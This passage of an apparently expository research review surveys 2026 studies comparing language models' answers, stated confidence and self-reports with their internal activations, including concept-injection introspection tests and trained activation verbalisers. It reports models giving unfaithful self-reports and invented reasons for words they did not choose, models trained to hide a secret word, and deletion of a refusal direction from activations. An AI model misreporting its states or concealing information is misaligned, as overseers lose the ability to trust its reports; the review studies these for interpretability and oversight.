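*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models completed two tasks with 5,000 common English nouns, in more than 17.5 million trials.

In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue word with 16 candidates and picked the two most related to it. Each cue had 313 trials, which together covered all the other nouns exactly once. In the free-association task, the model saw only the cue and wrote five associated words, 126 times per cue. For both tasks, the experimenters counted the responses to each cue, gave less weight to responses that were common across all cues, and treated two cues as similar if they drew similar responses.

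They also recorded the activation for each noun at every layer in four contexts. Two were the task prompts, one was a question about the word's meaning, and one was an average over 50 sentences from the web. They then correlated the similarities between these activations with the similarities from the answers and from several other sources:

| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with the model's activations |
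|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of word vectors trained on web text | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

These are averages over models, layers and contexts. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation. The results differed a lot between settings: the correlation for forced choice was 0.55 in Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice prompt but only 0.08 in Qwen2.5 7B with the averaged sentences. Close neighbours matched less well than the overall correlation might suggest. On average, only one of the five nouns with activations nearest to a given noun's was also among the five nearest according to forced choice.

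The match was best about 30% of the way through the network when the prompt focused on the word itself, and about 72% of the way through when the activation was averaged over sentences. Averaging mixes different senses and topics, which may obscure what the model represents about the word alone.

A model's internal similarities matched the other seven models' activations much better than they matched its own answers. The other models had no access to that model, but they had learned from similar text. So a model's answers could resemble its activations simply because both reflect how people use English nouns.

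To check whether the answers contained anything specific to the model, Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression to pairs drawn from 80% of the nouns and tested it on pairs from the remaining 20%. With FastText, BERT and the other models as predictors, the regression explained 56.9% of the variance in the new pairs. Adding the model's own answers raised this to 58.7%, and nearly all of the gain came from forced choice. The answers carry some structure specific to the model, but on average they add little to what other models predict.

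### Why the way of asking matters

Forced choice makes the model compare each cue with every other noun, including unrelated ones, so the experimenters can compare any two cues across the same set of responses. In free association, the models could respond with any English word but gave only about 22 different words per cue over all 126 runs, so many pairs of cues share few responses or none. "Violin" might then have a similarity of zero to both "hammer" and "justice", even if one of them is much closer to it in the activations.

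In support of this explanation, compressing the free-association data into fewer dimensions, which reduces the influence of rare responses, improved the match with the activations. It made little difference for the forced-choice data. The gap between the tasks was also wider for abstract nouns, such as those for feelings, than for plants, animals and food.

A model can also reveal an association when asked indirectly that it doesn't express when asked directly. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 had to pair names with words and often linked "Julia" with home and "Ben" with management. When someone asked it directly whether women are poor managers, it advised against stereotyping. A weak match between a model's words and its activations may therefore be due more to how the question was asked than to the model.

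### Moving an activation along a curve

Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and can't show that particular features of the activations cause the answers. Testing that requires an intervention. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) carried one out for a few simple concepts in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*.

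Researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each correct answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 and, separately, the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. The seven days formed a loop, in order, in both spaces. Distances along the two loops had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and for ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched the answers less well, with a correlation of only 0.36 for ages.

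The experimenters then replaced the activation with a series of points along the loop. As the points moved from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they used points on a straight line across the loop instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. They also searched for activations that would produce an orderly series of answers, and the ones they found lay closer to the loop than the straight line did.

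This is good evidence that the internal arrangement affects the answers. A further test makes it less likely that shared training text explains the whole match. The experimenters assigned arbitrary words to the points of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long sequence of words produced by a random walk across it. The arrangement existed only in the prompt, yet distances among the activations correlated at 0.99 with distances among the predicted next words.

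However, the concepts in these tests had a known order, and the outputs were probabilities for a single token. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer network, so an activation there passes through only a few more layers before the model outputs a word. Nobody has shown the same result for a paragraph in which a model describes its own state.

### Stated and internal confidence

To preserve order, a model only has to state a higher number when its internal confidence is higher.

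In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 open models. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. They measured internal confidence as the probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, the correlation between stated and internal confidence averaged only 0.135. It was 0.48 when they first averaged over each combination of model, task and prompt. A model's stated confidence may therefore be higher on some tasks for good reason and still be little help in deciding which answers to trust.

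Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel. If a model gives almost every answer a 9 or a 10, we can't tell from the scores which answer it was surer of. Models that used a wider range of scores tended to preserve more of the order of their internal confidence, but their scores were often further from the internal probabilities. Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised stated confidence and weakened its link to internal confidence.

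The confidence scores can still be useful for choosing among answers. When the experimenters sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano and took a vote, accuracy was 73%. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised accuracy to 78%.

An answer's probability is an imperfect measure of internal confidence. In models trained as assistants, it is often close to 1, which leaves little variation to compare with stated confidence. But the mismatch also appears with other measures. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and signals from behaviour and activations, although those signals agreed moderately with each other.

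*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible reason. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one linear probe predicted the confidence the model would state and another predicted its accuracy, but the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions. The model may therefore compute its stated confidence largely separately from the information that indicates whether it is right. The angle alone doesn't prove this, because readings along perpendicular directions can still be correlated.

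### A forecaster's two probabilities

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. The model reads articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability. The researchers compared that probability with the output of a probe they trained to predict from the model's activations whether the answer would turn out to be correct.

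The probe and the stated probability ranked forecasts equally well. Given one correct forecast and one incorrect one, each gave the correct forecast the higher value about 76% of the time. But the probe was better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to the actual rates of success. The average gap was 4.4 percentage points for the probe and 9.3 for the stated probability. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

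In this model, the words ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did, but their scale was distorted. Equal ranking scores don't show that the two signals agreed on each question, since they could have made different mistakes. The comparison also favours the probe, because training fitted its numbers to real outcomes.

The gaps were larger for two GLM models not specially trained for this forecasting task. Their stated probabilities were off by 26 and 29 points on average, and the probes by 10 and 5. The probes also ranked the forecasts better, but for the smaller model this advantage was no longer clear after the experimenters removed cases where the written reasoning had already revealed the answer. On mathematics problems, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence did slightly better than the probe once the experimenters had rescaled its numbers, though the probe was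 still better at ranking. Training and rescaling can therefore correct much of the distortion.

Most forecasts were largely settled before the model began to reason. The experimenters made the 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer immediately by giving it an empty reasoning section, and its stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the confidence it stated after reasoning. Its immediate answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning on 67% of questions, though this fell to 56% on one set of later news questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and mostly made the model more committed to an answer it already favoured.

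Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary repeated runs. The probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. They measured changes in the reasoning by overlap in words and characters, so they could have missed a short but important edit.

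### When nothing about the task has changed

If two situations are the same in the respect a report describes, the report should be the same. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested this in agents using four leading models from late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

Each agent had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error message. With every tool call, the agent also had to describe its current state and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 to 7. Some agents had a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and resetting their processing, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. Other agents had a neutral tool that returned a message that the system was working.

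After an agent used the reset tool, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average, although the task remained impossible. The fall ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, to 1.52 for Gemini. In one case, Opus went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. Ratings fell less in every model after agents used the neutral tool. Because agents chose when to use both tools, this is evidence against the explanation that they used the reset tool when their ratings were at a peak and would have fallen anyway.

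The tool's description was the main cause of the fall in ratings. When Szeider kept the description but replaced the message with a neutral one, ratings still fell by 1.29 points. The effect persisted in Gemini and Grok when they were told to ignore such language and report only on progress. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The model may have written what suited a story about relief, without any matching change in its internal state. Alternatively, the description may have changed that state, as a placebo can change a patient's pain, and the report may have been accurate. In either case, the ratings are poor evidence about progress on the task.

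The experiment can't distinguish between the two because it kept the task fixed but not the activations. The activations almost certainly changed, since different texts almost always produce different ones, but it is unknown whether the change was in anything the rating describes. Injecting a known concept and then asking about it, as in the test with "lightning", comes closer to testing this.

### When two states should count as one

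The word "same" needs a definition before anyone can test whether equivalent states get equivalent descriptions. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, propose one for latent reasoning, where a model works with vectors in place of written steps. If $g(c)$ is the vector for a context $c$, and $\mu_c$ is the distribution over what the model may output from there, they require

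$$g(c_1) = g(c_2) \iff \mu_{c_1} = \mu_{c_2}$$

Two contexts must share a vector if and only if they lead to the same distribution of outputs. For finished answers, the distribution is over meanings, so two wordings of the same answer must share a vector.

The vector must also be able to replace the text without changing what follows. Seddik and Fard proved that, for a finite set of inputs and under some further conditions, a set of vectors meets the whole definition exactly when it has four properties:

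- **Causality:** putting the vector in place of the written reasoning leaves the distribution over later text unchanged.
- **Minimality:** the vector keeps only what the output needs. If a question about whether 13 is prime also mentions *Hamlet*, the vector should leave *Hamlet* out.
- **Separability:** answers with different meanings get vectors that can be told apart.
- **Stability:** different wordings of one answer get the same vector, and a vector for an undecided question retains the range of possible answers.

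They then tested six existing methods using approximate measures of these four properties. The three methods that need no extra training failed on all four, and their vectors mostly encoded the question. Of the three trained methods, CODI and SIM-CoT failed only on minimality, while CoLaR failed on both minimality and causality.

The audit did not test whether different wordings of an answer get the same vector, and Seddik and Fard say that no measure for this exists yet. Ordinary activations can't meet the requirement of identical vectors, because different texts almost always lead to different states. At best, the states for two wordings could be close together or have the same effect on what the model does next. The audit also concerns vectors that stand in for text, so it doesn't test whether a model would describe two equivalent vectors in the same way.

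### One belief behind sixteen answers

Different ways of asking about the same belief should also produce compatible answers. Earlier models often gave incompatible ones. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's probability judgements about logically related events systematically broke the rules of probability.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number could account for a model's answers. It used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. For each case it collected 16 outputs, including a stated probability, multiple-choice judgements and yes-or-no decisions.

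They assumed that each case has one hidden degree of belief, $z$, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$, they used the formula

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A higher belief must always make a "yes" more likely, but each way of asking can have its own threshold. This restriction matters because a completely flexible formula could fit almost any behaviour to a single number.

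The experimenters estimated $z$ from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. Using the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other outputs. Weaker models did worse on both measures.

Stated probabilities did much better in Smolin and Wilder's experiment than in Zhang and colleagues', but the experiments measured different things and used different models. Smolin and Wilder compared a model's statements about an event with its decisions about the same event, while Zhang and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence in its answers with a token probability. A model can act consistently on the numbers it states even if they poorly reflect its internal probabilities.

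Smolin and Wilder also posed the same decision in three equivalent forms: as an instruction to act if the probability is above one third, as a rule that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was a bet, but this difference had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

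The test used only outputs, so it can't show that $z$ corresponds to anything in the activations. Every prompt about a given patient contained the same medical details, so a model could give consistent answers by judging those details afresh each time. Another experiment partly separated the belief from the case. Two models each wrote several pieces of reasoning about the same case, and the experimenters asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A model's decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities it gave after the same reasoning than from those it gave after different reasoning. But that reasoning was part of the prompt, so the agreement could again have come from shared text.

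## What models report about their own states when asked

Language models usually answer fluently when asked what they are thinking about, but the answer alone is weak evidence about the model's activations. Training text contains many descriptions people give of their own thoughts, so a model can learn to produce similar descriptions that don't depend on its own internal state. Follow-up questions don't help, because the model can answer them in the same way.

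To check a self-report, an experimenter has to know something about the state before asking. Szeider did not have such knowledge in the experiment with the reset tool. In concept injection, the experimenter has it because they add the vector for a known concept, such as bread, to the model's activations before asking the model what it notices. The J-lens test with "lightning" used this design from Lindsey (2026), who tried it on nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

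### What would count as introspection

Lindsey sets four conditions for counting a model's description of its own state as introspection. Two of them are that the description must be accurate and that it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state were different. A model's description of itself as a transformer is accurate but not grounded, because the model learned it in training rather than deriving it from its current state.

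The state's influence on the report must also stay inside the network. If steering makes a model write about oceans for several sentences, the model may then remark that it seems obsessed with oceans, but any reader of the transcript could notice that.

The last condition is that the model represents that it is in the state, rather than just putting the state into words. Suppose an injection pushes a model towards the word "love". Asked for its thoughts, the model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because of the push. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A push towards "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes", so the network has to do something further with the injection. This is only indirect evidence, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown that the condition holds.

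### Naming an injected concept

In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey used "Tell me about" prompts to make vectors for 50 words, as Gurnee and colleagues later did. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the reply. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent and the model claimed to have detected an injected thought, naming the right concept only after making that claim.

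Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting, with the injection about two-thirds of the way through the network. In terms of the commuting square, success means that injecting bread and then asking gives the reply that mentions bread. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model claimed to detect one.

The failures varied with the strength of the injection. When it was weak, the model usually reported nothing. When it was strong, the concept dominated the response, and a model injected with "dust" described seeing a speck of dust. In one trial the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another it mentioned amphitheatres, remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injection, so it may have detected the injection by reading its own output.

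To test whether injected vectors make a model more likely to say yes in general, Lindsey injected them before unrelated questions with the answer "no" and found no increase in yes answers. Lindsey also tested whether the model claims a detection only because that lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. In this version of the prompt, the model could name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18%.

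The results depended on the explanation in the prompt. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. Even in successful trials, the experiment can't verify the model's other claims, such as that the thought felt intense or out of place.

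### Thoughts, text and words it didn't choose

The concept vectors come from a model's activations on text, so the model might mistake an injected concept for a word in its prompt. Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. Every model did both well above chance, but the Opus models did much worse without an instruction to answer immediately. A fairly simple mechanism could explain the result, with different attention heads retrieving the text and the concept from different layers.

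In another experiment, Lindsey had the model read a sentence, without mentioning injection, and then began the model's reply for it with an unrelated word such as "bread", a technique called prefilling. Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the bread vector into the activations for the sentence, the model more often said it had meant the word, and made up a reason for having thought of it.

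Injecting the vector after the prefilled word had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended on activations from before the word, as if it compared the word with what it had been about to write. In Opus 4.1, injection had the strongest effect slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting at the layer that worked best for naming concepts had no effect on this answer, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. The model's report reflected its altered activations but was still false, because the model hadn't chosen the word.

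Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states, using a copying task like the one about citrus fruits. The model's activations resembled the vector for a word such as "aquariums" more when the prompt told it to think about aquariums than when the prompt told it not to, but the resemblance was usually above the baseline in both cases. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had about the same effect as telling the model to do so. In Opus 4.1 the resemblance faded by the last layer, while in the Claude 3 models it lasted through the last layer, where it could affect the next word. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require any awareness of the state.

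### How a model detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects injected concepts. They used transcoders, which express an MLP's computation as many separate features, only a few of which are active at once.

Gemma answers "no" by default when asked whether it detects an injected concept. A group of features in the later layers, which Macar and colleagues call gates, promotes this answer and is most active when nothing has been injected. Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, suppress the gates. They occur soon after the point of injection, and each responds to disturbances along its own direction. Some are related to the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is "granite", and others respond to interjections and changes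 of direction in ordinary text. If the evidence carriers suppress the gates enough, the model reports a detection.

Interventions on the features support this account. When the experimenters injected a concept but reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gate values from runs with an injection into runs without one made the model report an injection up to 25% of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, though no small set of carriers mattered much by itself.

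Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, once in each direction. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. A simpler explanation, that some concept vectors happen to point in a single direction that favours "yes", can't account for these pairs, because reversing a vector should then stop it from triggering detection.

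Naming the concept depends largely on other parts of the network. The experimenters forced the reply to begin by reporting a detection, so the model only had to supply the name. Resetting the gates lowered naming accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection also worked best with injections in the middle layers, while naming improved with injections towards the end of the network, where an added bread vector needs little further processing to become the word "bread".

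Models gain the ability to tell injected runs from ordinary ones in training after pretraining. The base version of Gemma claimed a detection in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a checkpoint from each stage of training, the ability appeared with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Training the model to imitate only the preferred responses didn't produce the ability, and neither did training it on shuffled pairs. The subject of the pairs mattered little, since pairs from any one subject area produced some of the effect.

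The same later training also seems to hide part of the ability. Models learn to refuse some requests, and researchers can remove much of this behaviour by deleting one direction from the activations. When Macar and colleagues did this, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model both made a detection and gave the right name rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The false alarm rate also rose, from zero to 7.3%.

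Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector on 400 concepts and added it on every run. On 100 new concepts, it raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept by about 55, with no false alarms. They think it mostly makes the model more assertive in reporting what it already detects. But the training targets were sentences that named the injected word, so some of the gain in naming may be newly learned.

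### Knowing that, but not what

If detection and naming are separate, a model might notice an injected concept but have to guess which concept it was. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, detection reached 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama at the best layers, while correct naming never exceeded 14% for either model.

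The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. "Apple" was the most common for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's specific wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's wrong guesses. The other guesses also tended to be pleasant, concrete and common words.

Several further results separate noticing from naming:

- When the experimenters made the model say "Bread" before the question, in place of "Ok", correct naming improved more than detection did at every layer.
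- When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the concept much less for injections in the later layers.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words for one of the injection layers.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, and that the continuing injection then pushes the right word into the reply. They compare this to an influential account in which people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent an explanation. An expression map of this kind would separate disturbed states from undisturbed ones, but merge all the disturbed ones.

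Control questions also show how easily injections make these models give false answers. At one of the better settings, injections made Qwen say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself, so its answers there are not evidence of introspection.

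### Signals that don't reach the reply

A model may deny that a concept was injected into its activations even when those activations contain evidence of the injection. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and removed the injected vector before asking about it. The wording of that exchange was fixed in advance, so the model could not learn about the injection from its own words. With the vector removed, nothing was pushing the model towards the concept when it answered, and it could detect the injection only from the stored activations for the earlier text.

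By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But with an injection, the logit lens showed "yes" approaching 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropping sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald also found signals in the middle layers of their two models that weakened towards the end. Gates like those in Gemma are a plausible cause, but nobody has tested whether Qwen has them.

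The signal was clearer in the model's answers when the prompt briefly explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. Other results from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues make it doubtful that the explanation taught the model how to find the signal. Accuracy on a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient was 84% when the prompt contained meaningless filler text and 68% when it didn't. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

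The activations also held information about which concept had been injected. The experimenters gave Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and used the logit lens to read its choice near the end of the network. With the best prompt, Qwen correctly identified programming almost every time, death 89% of the time and truth 86%, but never cats or bread. The same prompt gave only chance accuracy at detecting whether a concept had been injected, which again suggests that a model can identify injected concepts without reliably detecting injections.

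This seems to contradict the view that detection doesn't depend on content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection's effects can persist without the model recognising that the injection caused them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their readout can't rule this out.

### Detection or lost confidence

*Introspection or entropy?* (2026), a forum post with tests on 14 open models, suggests how a model could report an injected thought without detecting it. On this account, adding a vector disrupts the network and makes its answer less certain, so a firm "no" to the question about injected thoughts shifts towards "yes". Once the model has answered "yes", the vector, which is still active, leads it to name the concept.

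Lindsey counted answers to the control questions, which might have missed such an effect. Suppose an injection adds 5 to the score of "yes" relative to "no". If the difference was −2 before the injection, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 95%. If it was −15, as it might be for "Is the Earth flat?", the same injection leaves the probability below 0.01%. The post therefore compares scores. On average across the 14 models, injections raised the relative score of "yes" no more for the question about injected thoughts than for the factual questions, though individual models differed strongly in both directions.

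In another test, researchers asked models about one concept while injecting a different one. No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the two concepts matched. This counts against the models recognizing the injected concept, but it would also be expected if they detect an injection without identifying the concept. In a third test, the obvious answers were "yes", so a loss of confidence should have moved the models towards "no". This happened in several models but not in others.

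A *Latent Introspection* researcher replied that the post's experiments kept the vector active while the model answered, which adds noise and makes the concept's name more likely. *Latent Introspection* switched the vector off before the model answered. Lederman and Mahowald also measured the ratio of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which avoids the problem with counting answers, and found that injections made "yes" less likely on questions with an obvious "no". Lost confidence probably explains some results in open models, particularly where experimenters leave the vector on, but it doesn't explain these results.

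### The case against calling it introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that an accurate report of an injection would not establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they require the model to have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on internal states in a way nobody could work out from the input alone. They also require the report to come from a second-order representation, one that is about another internal state.

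Some apparent successes fail the test of privileged access. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed a model sentences with labels computed from its own activations, and it learned to label new sentences correctly. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the words' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, and the classifiers did at least as well as the model. When the labels came from an arbitrary direction unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

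Concept injection passes this test, because the vector appears nowhere in the text. However, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that reports an injection may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they altered only the prompt, using a long passage that told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on ordinary trials and reported one on 10.9% of real injections, but it also reported one on 48.5% of the trials with the altered prompt.

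Gemma had no way to report a manipulated prompt in that test, and a model might reasonably describe such a passage as an injected thought. Trials that offered prompt manipulation as a third answer provide stronger evidence. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B classified 40.2% of real injections as injections and 37.6% as prompt manipulations.

This shows that success in the original experiment doesn't require sensitivity specifically to injections. It is weaker evidence that models lack such sensitivity, and Singh and colleagues don't claim that models lack it. The obsessive passage was in the prompt, yet in the same test Llama recognised it as a prompt manipulation only 27.7% of the time, so the model may have had trouble with the task itself. Llama's best results also came from injecting at layer 2 of 80, and an injection that early resembles a change to the input much more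 than one made two-thirds of the way through the model.

The requirement of a second-order representation is harder to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is unusually long. Such a rule could be very reliable without involving any introspection. They suggest looking for a feature that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as hedging its answers. The feature should respond to the abnormality itself, even when the usual cue is missing.

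The circuit in Gemma provides some such evidence, since it combines many signals rather than applying a single threshold. Singh and colleagues cite it as a first step. But some of its evidence carriers also respond to surprises in ordinary text, which fits their suggestion of a general detector for anything irregular.

Part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Song and colleagues (2025), whose definition Lindsey quotes with approval, require only that a model learn about its states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation. Detecting an injected vector plausibly meets this standard, because the transcript contains no trace of it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only this weaker kind of introspection. They say they haven't shown the stronger kind, and no other experiment has shown it so far.

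### Training models to report and explain

Researchers can also train models to report their states. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained DeepSeek-7B on injections of 40 concepts. Each injection affected only the last token of the prompt, so the model had to carry the information forward while it wrote. Before training, the model detected and named the injected concept in 1 of 240 trials. Afterwards it did so in 70% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 60 trials without an injection. On 20 new concepts, success ranged from 85% at the weakest injection to 55% at the strongest, where the model tended to repeat itself.

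The model succeeded on new concepts, so it had learned more than a list of vectors. It may still have learned a direct translation from vectors to words, and Fonseca Rivera doesn't claim that the model represents its own states as its own.

A model's account of its decisions is closer to what people want from an agent. Singh and colleagues call an experiment in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett et al., 2025) the most carefully controlled positive result in this area. Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 people with random preferences, such as how much each one cares about the size or price of a flat. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on example choices those people would make, but never showed the models the preferences as numbers.

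The models then had to report how heavily they weighed each attribute. Their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights their choices revealed. Models without this training couldn't guess the weights. The trained models couldn't infer the answers from their earlier choices, because the questions came in separate conversations. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for new kinds of choices. It also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers hadn't trained into them.

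The reports therefore depended on something inside the models and preserved much of the order of the weights. But training on the choices may also have stored a fact about the preferences, which the model later retrieves much as it would any other fact. In that case, the report would describe how the model usually decides without drawing on the computation behind any particular decision.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own internal features and the causes of their outputs. They found that a model explains its own internals better than a different model does, and took this as a sign of privileged access. Singh and colleagues think the advantage comes from the architecture, because a model already works with its own activation format, while another model must first learn to translate it.

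## Translating activations into text with a trained verbaliser

A self-report can fail because information in the network never reaches the reply, as when the signal for "yes" faded in Qwen's last layers. Researchers can avoid this problem by copying an activation out of the model they are studying, the target model, and giving it to a verbaliser. This method doesn't depend on the target model detecting or reporting its own state. But a verbaliser is also a language model, so it can write plausible sentences whether or not it uses the activation.

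### Asking questions about an activation

Early methods needed no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a general scheme in which the experimenter records an activation while a model reads one prompt, then patches it into a second prompt worded to bring out the information. For example, an activation for soccer could replace the question mark in "The sport is ?".

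A model that hasn't been trained to translate activations into text does it poorly, because it has never received another layer's activations as input. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on questions about short texts, giving each method only one activation from Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 to 1, patching scored 0.027, while LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt), the trained verbaliser described earlier, scored 0.475.

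Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a much wider range of questions. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After an early layer, the software adds each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

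$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The formula rescales the activation $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, the vector it is added to. If $h_i$ has length 10 and $v_i$ has length 200, the oracle receives $v_i$ divided by 20.

The million or so training examples all had known answers. Some questions were about an instruction in the target model's prompt, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it was in a particular language. In the largest group, the verbaliser had to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded activations. Researchers can generate any number of these examples from ordinary text.

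The oracles also worked on models they hadn't been trained on. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it, as in the game Taboo. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

A verbaliser might only be recovering the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some common tests, a model given only the input text did as well as verbalisers given the activations. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name, so the answers weren't in the prompt. The oracle's accuracy on questions about these people was low, at about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

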